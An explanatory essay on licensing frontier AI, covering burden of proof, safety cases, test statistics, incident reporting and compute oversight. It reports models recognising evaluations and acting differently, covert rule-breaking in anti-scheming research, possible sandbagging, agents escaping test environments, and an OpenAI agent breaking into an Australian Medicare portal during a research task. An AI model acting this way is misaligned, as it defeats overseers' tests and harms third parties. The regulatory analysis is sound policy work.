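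### Clause 22 of the British superintelligence bill

ControlAI's May 2026 draft of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill does not offer licences, so a defendant has none to produce in court. Clause 22(1) extends liability to individuals who are partly responsible for an offence by another person, which can be a company, or who take part in activities that contribute to it. Under clause 17, an individual who commits one of the main offences could go to prison for life, and clause 18 applies the same penalties to work on automated AI research.

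Clause 22(2) gives an individual a defence if they "show" that they did not intend to take part in activities that would or might contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

Suppose an engineer maintained the storage system for a training run. Her managers told her that the model was a coding assistant, and she never saw its test results. A court has convicted her employer of recklessly risking the development of superintelligence, relying partly on the presumption of risk in clause 8. Clause 22(1) does not mention her state of mind, so the prosecutor may need to prove only that her work contributed. Whether she was to blame would then arise mainly in her defence.

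If "show" means "prove", the jury must convict her even when it thinks there is a 45% chance that she could not reasonably have known. She could then receive a life sentence even though she may have been deceived, which is close to the situation that troubled Lord Steyn in *Lambert*. A British court would probably read down the duty to show lack of intention and knowledge. The word "show" would be little obstacle, because the drug statute in *Lambert* used the stronger word "prove".

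The duty to show reasonable steps is a closer case. *Grundy* quotes a Canadian judge, Peter Cory, who thought it fair to make polluters and manufacturers prove that they had taken reasonable precautions. ControlAI could argue that AI companies are in a similar position and, unlike terrorist organisations, keep plenty of records. But those records belong to the company, so an engineer who has lost her job may have no access to the messages that would clear her, and clause 22 gives her no right to obtain them. The comparison with a manufacturer therefore fits a chief executive better than it fits her.

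Even if a court read down the whole clause, she would still need to produce evidence on all three points, and the prosecutor could defeat the defence by disproving any one of them beyond reasonable doubt. If her company had a legal team that answered questions about the project and she never asked, the prosecutor might show that she had missed a reasonable step. Carelessness could then make her guilty of an offence with a possible life sentence. The presumption of innocence would do little to prevent this because, as the High Court explained in *Grundy*, Article 6 governs how the state proves an offence, not what conduct Parliament makes criminal. To protect her, Parliament would have to change the offence itself, for example by requiring the prosecutor to prove that an employee knew what the project was for.

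## What an applicant must show to obtain a licence

In American law, a company applying for a licence usually bears the burden of proof because it is asking for a permission it does not yet have. The presumption of innocence does not apply, because nobody has accused the applicant of a crime.

### The party that wants the order must prove its case

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, places the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise (5 U.S.C. § 556(d)). The Act counts licensing decisions as orders, so a developer that applies for a licence is the proponent and bears the burden. If the agency later wants to revoke the licence, the agency becomes the proponent and usually has to prove its case.

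In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act means the burden of persuasion, so a claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The case concerned Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner who had claimed benefits for black lung disease. A judge had found that he had the disease and that it had totally disabled him, relying on a Department of Labor rule that decided evenly balanced cases in the claimant's favour. The Court rejected that rule. Under the Court's reading, a developer would lose its licence application if two equally good teams of testers disagreed about its model.

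The Court had already decided in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that the ordinary civil standard of proof applies in these hearings. Unless Congress sets a different standard, an applicant therefore has to show that it more likely than not meets the conditions for a licence.

Section 556(d) covers only formal hearings, in which an official takes evidence and decides on the record. Congress could instead let officials grant AI licences on written submissions alone, and it could write its own rule on the burden of proof. Congress has allowed an unusual rule for pesticides. When the Environmental Protection Agency moves to cancel a pesticide's registration, it needs only enough evidence to call the registration into question. Whoever wants to keep the product on the market must then persuade the agency that it should stay there. Under a similar AI law, the authority could present new research on how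 to defeat a licensed model's safeguards, and the developer would have to show that the safeguards still worked.

### Licensing a reactor before it exists

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has long followed the same principle in its own hearings. Its rule, 10 CFR 2.325, puts the burden of proof on the applicant or the proponent of an order, unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. Residents who oppose a reactor have to identify a specific dispute and offer some support for it. Once they have done so, the company has to persuade the commission on that point. (President Trump ordered a complete revision of the commission's regulations in May 2025, which may change the wording of these long-standing rules.)

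To obtain an operating licence, the company must give "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public and that the company will follow the regulations. The rule attaches no probability to this phrase. Opponents of a Virginia plant argued that the standard required proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976).

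Traditionally, a company also needed an earlier permit to build the reactor, when there was nothing to test and the design might be incomplete. It could get the permit if it described the main features, identified the unanswered safety questions, planned research to answer them, and gave reasonable assurance that it would have the answers by the time it finished building.

Trade unions challenged a permit of this kind for Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 because the company would still have to prove that the reactor was safe before running it. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side and not the public's. The reactor got its operating licence. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was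 hurt.

A licence to train a frontier model would resemble the construction permit, and Douglas's warning would apply to a company that had already paid for most of a training run. Unlike a half-built reactor, which contains no fuel, a half-trained model may already have dangerous abilities, and staff can use it or a thief can copy it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November 2026 that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. An authority that licensed training based on a plan would therefore need to review the model again before the run finished. It could, for example, require the developer to stop at agreed points, test a saved copy and update its safety evidence before continuing.

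Nuclear engineers also have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, which they can combine into an estimate of a whole plant's risk of failure. AI developers have no comparable records for the components of a model, whose behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody designed individually.

### Why make the developer justify itself first?

In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed "unlawfulness by default" for high-risk AI. A developer would have to show that its system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that it had a legitimate purpose and legal basis. They argued that requiring companies to explain their systems is not enough, because a company can explain how a system works without giving a good reason for using it.

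Their argument is easiest to apply to a system with one use. A company selling software to screen job applicants can test the software on past applications and compare the results for men and women. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to justify thousands of uses, including some it has not thought of.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to catastrophic risks. The regulator would set the highest level of risk it will accept, and the developer would have to show that its activities stay below that level. It would not be enough to point out that nobody had found a danger. The developer's evidence would include how the model behaves, what researchers can see of its internal workings and how the company trained it. It would also cover the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies, much as the nuclear commission considers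 whether a company will follow the rules.

The House of Commons Business Committee also wants developers of designated high-risk AI systems to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release. The committee's November report listed the lack of "safety-proof evidence before release" among ten gaps in British law. In September, the committee planned to ask the companies whether they should decide for themselves which models needed independent testing, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*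 (2026).

These recommendations fall between registration and licensing. The developer has to produce evidence, but a power to prohibit a release implies that the release is lawful unless prohibited. The bill would need to specify whether a developer could go ahead while the regulator was still reviewing its assessment. If so, a developer might be able to submit a weak assessment shortly before launch and release the model anyway.

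The committee would also have ministers decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from the institute. This would make a developer's burden much clearer. At present, as Society for Computers & Law reports, companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. One company could therefore release a model while another held back a model with identical test results. If ministers set a public limit, an applicant would have to prove that its model was within it, and could not argue that the limit should be higher.

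The British government has so far preferred to regulate AI where people use it. When a parliamentarian asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied in April 2026 that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic tool, which the hospital can stop using, but it protects much less against a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

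### The parts of a safety case

Most proposals for advance justification would have developers submit a safety case, the kind of structured argument that ControlAI would require. British regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and military equipment.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A person without scientific training who uses the model through the company's website cannot get enough help to make a biological weapon |
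| Argument | A filter blocks dangerous answers, and any that get past it are too incomplete to use |
| Evidence | 3,000 attempts to defeat the filter, and a laboratory trial comparing novices who had the model with novices who did not |
| Challenge | All the attempts were in English, the trial lasted only a day, and somebody who stole the weights could remove the filter |

The company's claim applies only to the setting it describes. If the company decided to publish the weights, the same evidence would prove very little, because anyone could run the model without the filter. The Commons committee would require a reassessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. Letting the model order laboratory supplies would be such a change, even if the weights stayed the same.

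*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) identified four kinds of argument that a developer might use. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it was able to do harm. The developer could also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that had earned trust as advisers. Inability is the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to argue as models improve. A developer with a very capable model has to rely more on its controls or on the model's good behaviour, and the evidence for good behaviour is the most open to dispute.

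A case can also be weak even when each of its steps is reasonable. If a claim requires five independent steps to be correct, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the reviewer's confidence in the whole case is 0.95^5, or about 77%. A developer can raise that confidence by adding a second line of defence that works even if the first fails, but only if the same mistake would not defeat both.

The challenge matters because the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The document left many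 hazards unresolved and missed the one that probably caused the fire.

An AI licensing authority could guard against this by paying a separate team to attack the safety case and requiring the developer to answer each objection. The attackers should have only a burden of production. If they show that a filter was tested only in English, the developer should have to test it in other languages or explain why language makes no difference. Requiring the attackers to prove that the filter fails in Korean would shift the burden of persuasion back to the authority.

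### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the authority will license a model only if its filter fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get a dangerous answer. The developer makes *n* independent attempts and the filter stops them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For a failure rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time, this expression equals 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is approximately

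*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper confidence bound because a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were any higher.

| Attempts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

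With 300 clean attempts, the developer cannot show at this level of confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, nor can the authority use these results to prove that it is higher. The application therefore fails under a licensing regime, while under a registration regime the model goes on sale.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be too high, because someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. The right limit therefore depends on how many people will try, how many attempts the company allows them and how much harm one answer can do. A company that closes an account after three suspicious requests could reasonably argue for a looser limit than one that publishes its model's weights.

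The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a developer rewords each of 30 dangerous questions 100 times, it has made 3,000 attempts, but the filter may treat all versions of a question alike. In the worst case, the developer has made only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound is close to 10%.

A developer could also get a clean record by repeating a test until it passes. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the developer runs batches of 3,000 attempts until one batch has no failures. Each batch has about a 5% chance of being clean, so the developer has a better than even chance of getting a clean one within 14 batches. The authority would see the problem only if it knew about the other 13. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees drug trials and their results on roughly the same schedule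 as the company, because the company must register the drug with the agency before studying it in people. An AI licensing law could likewise require developers to register their tests in advance and report every result.

### When a model can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. It may not, because users find approaches that testers never considered, and companies connect models to tools that were not part of the test. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

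Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Test results are less reliable evidence if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), including researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that this happens. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models'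 written reasoning sometimes showed that they knew they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models recognised the tests.

More capable models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be worse at recognising when they are being tested.

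Test recognition could greatly weaken the evidence in a licence application. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but recognises 80% of them as tests and would behave well in those however it behaves in use. Only the other 600 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The developer might not know the 80% figure, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

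This problem is most serious for claims about a model's own intentions. It is less serious for a filter separate from the model, since the filter handles a request the same way whoever sent it. It is also somewhat less serious for tests of ability, although a model could deliberately do badly on them.

A developer can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on records of real use, and it can also look for other kinds of evidence. Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining tests of behaviour with studies of a model's internal workings and trials in more realistic settings. They add that researchers have mostly studied the inner workings of small models, and that it was unclear in 2024 whether the newer methods would give useful results for large ones. An authority should therefore accept different forms of evidence but still require the developer to supply it. For example, a developer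 should be able to use good evidence that its training never rewarded deception, even though this is not a test result.

### Is the burden of proof a ban in disguise?

Some critics argue that if developers had to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt, no one could develop frontier AI, because no one knows what such a proof would look like. If a government applied the rule anyway, these critics expect that officials would either accept thousands of pages of paperwork that only a large company could afford to produce, or ask for proof of something narrow and easy to check that has little to do with catastrophe.

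The critics are probably right about that standard. In the five-step safety case, the reviewer was 77% confident that the claim was true. For the same evidence, the result depends heavily on the standard of proof.

| Standard | Rough probability, for illustration | Result at 77% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Licence |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75% | Licence, narrowly |
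| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 95% | Refusal |
| Reasonable assurance | No fixed figure | Depends on expert judgement |

Developers can therefore bear the burden of proof and still obtain licences. Under the ordinary civil standard, which American agencies would apply by default, a developer could proceed even if considerable doubt remained.

That doubt can be dangerous, however. Suppose the government accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. A reviewer is 77% confident that the model is exactly at that limit, but thinks there is a 23% chance that the safety case is wrong and the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

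0.77 × 0.0001 + 0.23 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0024

This is about 1 in 420, or 24 times the limit, although the developer has comfortably met the civil standard. A better rule would apply the limit to the overall estimate, including the chance that the safety case is wrong. The developer could then improve its application by adding a safeguard that would still work if its main argument failed. Raising the standard of proof would give it less reason to do this, because that standard concerns only how likely the argument is to fail, not how bad the failure would be.

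No reviewer could calculate the risk of catastrophe with much confidence, so an authority that set a limit such as 1 in 100 would have to translate it into facts that a developer could prove to the civil standard. It might require a filter failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on registered tests, a security team able to resist a criminal gang, and a tested procedure for withdrawing the model. When it wrote the rules, the authority would have to justify why meeting these requirements keeps the risk low enough.

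### Where drug-style approval fits AI poorly

Carpenter and Ezell examined whether governments could regulate frontier AI as the FDA regulates medicines. They call the FDA's system approval regulation, in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. Companies follow the regulator's instructions on how to test because they can't sell their product without acceptable results. They also want to keep the regulator's trust because they expect to seek approval for other products. That incentive should work on frontier developers too, since they release models even more often than drug companies release medicines.

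AI licensing also lacks other conditions that help the FDA. Thousands of patients who take a drug are taking the same molecule, so the regulator can combine their experiences. But a model changes when somebody fine-tunes it or builds it into a system with new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to tell when a product is new enough to need approval, and whether test results or incident reports for one version apply to another. An applicant that had made 3,000 attempts on last month's model might have to start again, or argue that the changes were too small to matter.

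Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Many medicines can damage the liver, for instance, and researchers have long been able to measure that damage and estimate how likely it is. Assessors of frontier AI may be able to identify a possible disaster but not estimate its probability, and there may be other disasters that nobody has thought of. A model can therefore pass every test and still fail in a way that nobody tested for. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of models with the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. American regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

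Drug regulation offers a partial answer with the surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink because waiting to see who lives longer would take years. A model's score on a hacking exercise is a similar stand-in for the damage it could do to a real network. Doctors can eventually check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but nobody can ethically check a stand-in for catastrophe that way. If an accident provided the data, it would be too late for the licence decision.

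The authority would also need people to check what applicants submit. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and that bank regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. No AI authority has anything comparable. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish tests that it lets them postpone. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. An AI authority should be wary of granting a licence on the promise of later testing, especially when a developer intends to publish the model's weights, because it could not withdraw them if the results were bad.

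Carpenter and Ezell think that perhaps the most important obstacles to approval are the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 without a general power to refuse new medicines, and took decades to develop the testing methods it now relies on. Incident reports and the register that McKernon and colleagues proposed could give AI regulators similar experience. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst risks may arise while the regulator is still learning, and may be hard to recover from. A government that took this seriously could at first require licences only for the few most capable models, and accept that it would sometimes refuse a licence because the applicant had no good way to prove its model safe.

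## Reporting duties and the detection of undeclared training

A developer that expects the authority to refuse it a licence may decide not to apply. It then submits no safety case and is unlikely to report an accident during a hidden training run.

Hidden developers are less of a problem under a registration regime than under a prohibition regime. Filing a notice is easy and the authority cannot refuse a truthful one, so most companies have little to gain by staying off the register. The authority mainly needs the companies it already knows to report truthfully and on time. Under a prohibition regime, the authority needs the same from its licensees, but the developers it most wants to stop have a strong reason to stay unknown. It has to learn about them from somebody else, such as a data centre, a chip maker or an employee.

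Even reports from well-known companies are hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### The Medicare portal case

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools) broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, the agent first failed to get non-public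 data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, a national intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on 19 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low.

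| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI monitoring its agents more closely |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI reporting sooner |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Services Australia reading the email and alerting the intelligence agency sooner |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learnt that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after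 OpenAI breach*.

### Would any deadline have applied?

The table compares five reporting rules or plans. The last column counts each deadline from 12 August, assuming that OpenAI discovered the intrusion that day and that the rule covered it.

| Rule or plan | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Date in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent risks an appropriate authority such as the police | 27 August |
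| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 15 August |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 17 August |
| Australia's plan of 10 November | "Incidents", not yet defined | "Rapidly" | The Australian government | None |
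| UK amendment of 19 October | AI cyber incidents, with details to follow | Not yet set | Not yet set | None |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all three deadlines, but the two American ones would probably not have applied. Under SB 53, an incident is critical if somebody dies or is injured because of stolen weights or a loss of control over the model, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. It is also critical if, outside a test designed to provoke this, the model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The agent got past an Australian website's defences, but the published account does not suggest that it deceived OpenAI.

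New York's definition is almost the same, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and the law does not take effect until January 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said California's reports are meant to track severe or high-risk events. Many people would consider an agent that hacks a government website to finish a research task high-risk, but shortening California's deadline to an hour would have made no difference.

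A California report might not have reached Australia either. The reporting section, as reproduced on the legal database CounselStack, lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or the victims. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only an anonymised annual summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

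The European deadline is the most likely to have applied. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. But the company could have argued that a low-impact intrusion was not serious, or that the code did not cover an internal agent attacking a website outside the EU. If those arguments failed, it would have had to report to the EU, not the Australian government.

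Australia's government wants a broader reporting trigger. Its review of the case recommended considering time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause. It also suggested protections to encourage companies to report near misses. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan does not define "incident", "rapidly" or "frontier AI company". The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

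It is even less clear what would trigger a reporting duty in Britain. The government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that it could learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation will follow. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an attack and not to AI companies.

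A reporting duty on victims alone would have achieved nothing in the Medicare case before 11 September, because Services Australia did not know about the intrusion before it saw OpenAI's email that day. Even then, the deadline would have been arguable. Regulated British organisations must currently notify their regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting*. Under that rule, Services Australia would have had until 14 September if it became aware when it saw the email, or until 18 September if it became aware when it confirmed the weakness. It told the intelligence agency on 15 September.

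New York's law may leave similar room for argument. Berman and Oberfield (2025) described the 72-hour reporting period as starting when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, written in December 2025 before the governor signed the final version. Under that wording, a company could spend weeks deciding whether an event qualified. A legislature could prevent this by starting the period when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and letting it correct the report later. SB 53 already allows amended reports.

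A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and review the records promptly. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would do more monitoring during training and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

### Using a report against the company that made it

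A company has less reason to report an incident if the regulator can use the report to punish it. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI would therefore extend "limited-use protections", under which regulators could not use certain compulsory reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company on other evidence, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

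Under this rule, a regulator could use the report to decide where to look, but would have to prove any violation from other evidence, such as the victim's server logs. If the protection also covered evidence that investigators found by following up the report, a company could avoid nearly any penalty by reporting first, because in a case like Medicare investigators would have found nothing without the report.

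ControlAI's May draft of the British superintelligence bill takes the opposite approach, letting officials use information from its monitoring and enforcement powers to prosecute offences under the bill. To encourage people to come forward, clause 23 reduces liability for anyone who materially helps to expose another person's offence before becoming a suspect in the same case. This could persuade one company in a joint project to report the others. It offers less to a company that acted alone, which would have to rely on the separate protection for accidents.

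### What computing suppliers can report

A company that trains a model on rented chips leaves records with the supplier. Under a know-your-customer duty, the supplier must also verify who the customer is, as banks do to help the police trace criminal money.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed such a duty for American cloud companies with foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed part of the proposal's legal basis. The presumption in the American chip rule of November 2026 instead puts indirect pressure on data centres to disclose their customers.

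ControlAI's proposed compute licence would require know-your-customer checks at any site with more than about 100 Nvidia H100 chips. These checks would cover many customers, but billing records could narrow the search. Even with the chips at full speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2.8 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers, or about 1.4 million with 8-bit numbers. If the authority could add up each customer's use across all suppliers, it could disregard customers whose total was well below 1.4 million hours. That would protect small customers' privacy and spare officials from investigating users such as university departments. For the remaining customers, high use would justify questions but would not prove training, because a company serving a popular chatbot can use as many chip-hours as one training a new model.

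Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing and also develop AI, so a laboratory that had to explain its plans to its supplier might be informing a competitor. The law could avoid this by having the supplier report how much computing the customer uses and the customer tell the authority directly what it is for.

### Clause 12 of the British bill

Clause 12 of ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary designate suppliers of computing, giving priority to those that provide a significant share of the country's supply. A designated supplier would have three kinds of duty.

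| Duty | Content | When |
|---|---|---|
| Customer register | Each customer's identity, the amount of computing and its purpose, so far as the supplier knows it | On request |
| Capacity return | Total capacity, the share going to each large customer, and material changes | At intervals set in regulations |
| Report of suspicion | Knowledge or suspicion that someone is using the computing for an offence under the bill | When the supplier knows or suspects this |

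Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report suspicions. Failing to comply with clause 12 without a reasonable excuse could lead to a civil penalty, and giving false information to conceal something could lead to up to two years in prison.

The words "so far as is known to the provider" limit the register's value, because a supplier that never asks about a customer's purpose has nothing to record. The clause also does not expressly require suppliers to verify identities. Regulations might partly fill these gaps, but clause 12 expressly empowers the Home Secretary to set only the intervals, form and proportions for the returns. It would be safer for Parliament to require suppliers, in the clause itself, to ask about purpose and verify identities.

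The capacity returns may also miss some large customers, because suppliers would have to name a customer only if it used more than a set share of their capacity. If that share were 5%, a supplier with 20,000 chips would have to name any customer using more than 1,000, while one with 400,000 chips would have to name only those using more than 20,000. A threshold set as a fixed number of chips would be the same for both suppliers.

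The word "suspects" in clause 12 could produce too many reports. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money-laundering case, the Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. If a court read clause 12 the same way, a cautious supplier would report many lawful customers. Banks already report many of theirs, and British law enforcement receives more than 800,000 reports of suspicious financial activity a year.

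For AI the numbers would be smaller, but most reports could still be wrong. If 2 of a country's 2,000 large customers were training illegally, and suppliers reported both of them along with 5% of the others, the authority would receive about 102 reports, of which about 100 would be false alarms. The Home Secretary would have to publish guidance on what should make a supplier suspicious, and good guidance could reduce the number of false alarms. A report would still be much better grounds for further questions than for a penalty.

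Suppliers' other duties are no substitute for these reports. A minister told MPs in the *Clause 15* debate (TheyWorkForYou) that, under the separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, data centres would report a wide range of incidents and near misses to the communications regulator Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre. Those reports concern disruption and future risks to the data centre, and an unlicensed training run may cause neither.

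### Keeping track of the chips

Customer registers depend on the authority knowing which suppliers exist. A chip registry would record the owner and location of each advanced chip when it left the factory, and owners would report any sale or move. The first entries would be fairly easy to collect because a few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and fewer still manufacture them.

A registry could also give prosecutors a simpler offence to prove. If owners had to account for their chips and an inspector found 2,000 missing, prosecutors would not have to show what anyone had computed with them. The law would need to allow for theft, fire and honest paperwork mistakes, and the owner would usually have the best evidence of these.

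Physical counts are slow, so some proposals would have chips confirm their own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips that American companies export. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that could help customers locate their chips. Location checks can measure how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network can also cause the delay.

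Electricity use and satellite images can help find large data centres. An H100 uses about 700 watts, or perhaps twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 would use about 140 megawatts. A site that size needs large cooling equipment and a substantial grid connection, which are difficult to build without a utility or a satellite operator noticing. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched a public database that uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of the largest AI data centres.

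The 5,000-chip run in the earlier example would use only about 7 megawatts, as much as many factories and ordinary data centres. If an authority investigated every site of that size, most of its leads would be false. At a large site, neither the electricity bill nor the image would show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

### How many chips would an inspector have to check?

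An authority with a complete registry does not need to examine every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is running unlicensed training, a random check misses it with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of finding it, the authority needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

When *f* is small, this is close to 3/*f*, for the same reason that *n* safety tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

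| Share of chips misused | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips involved. In a country with 1 million registered chips, the 5,000-chip run would occupy 0.5% of them, and the authority would need 598 checks. With 2 million registered chips, the same run would occupy 0.25%, and the authority would need 1,197. These figures assume that the checks are random, that the registry lists the chips involved, and that a check always detects unlicensed training.

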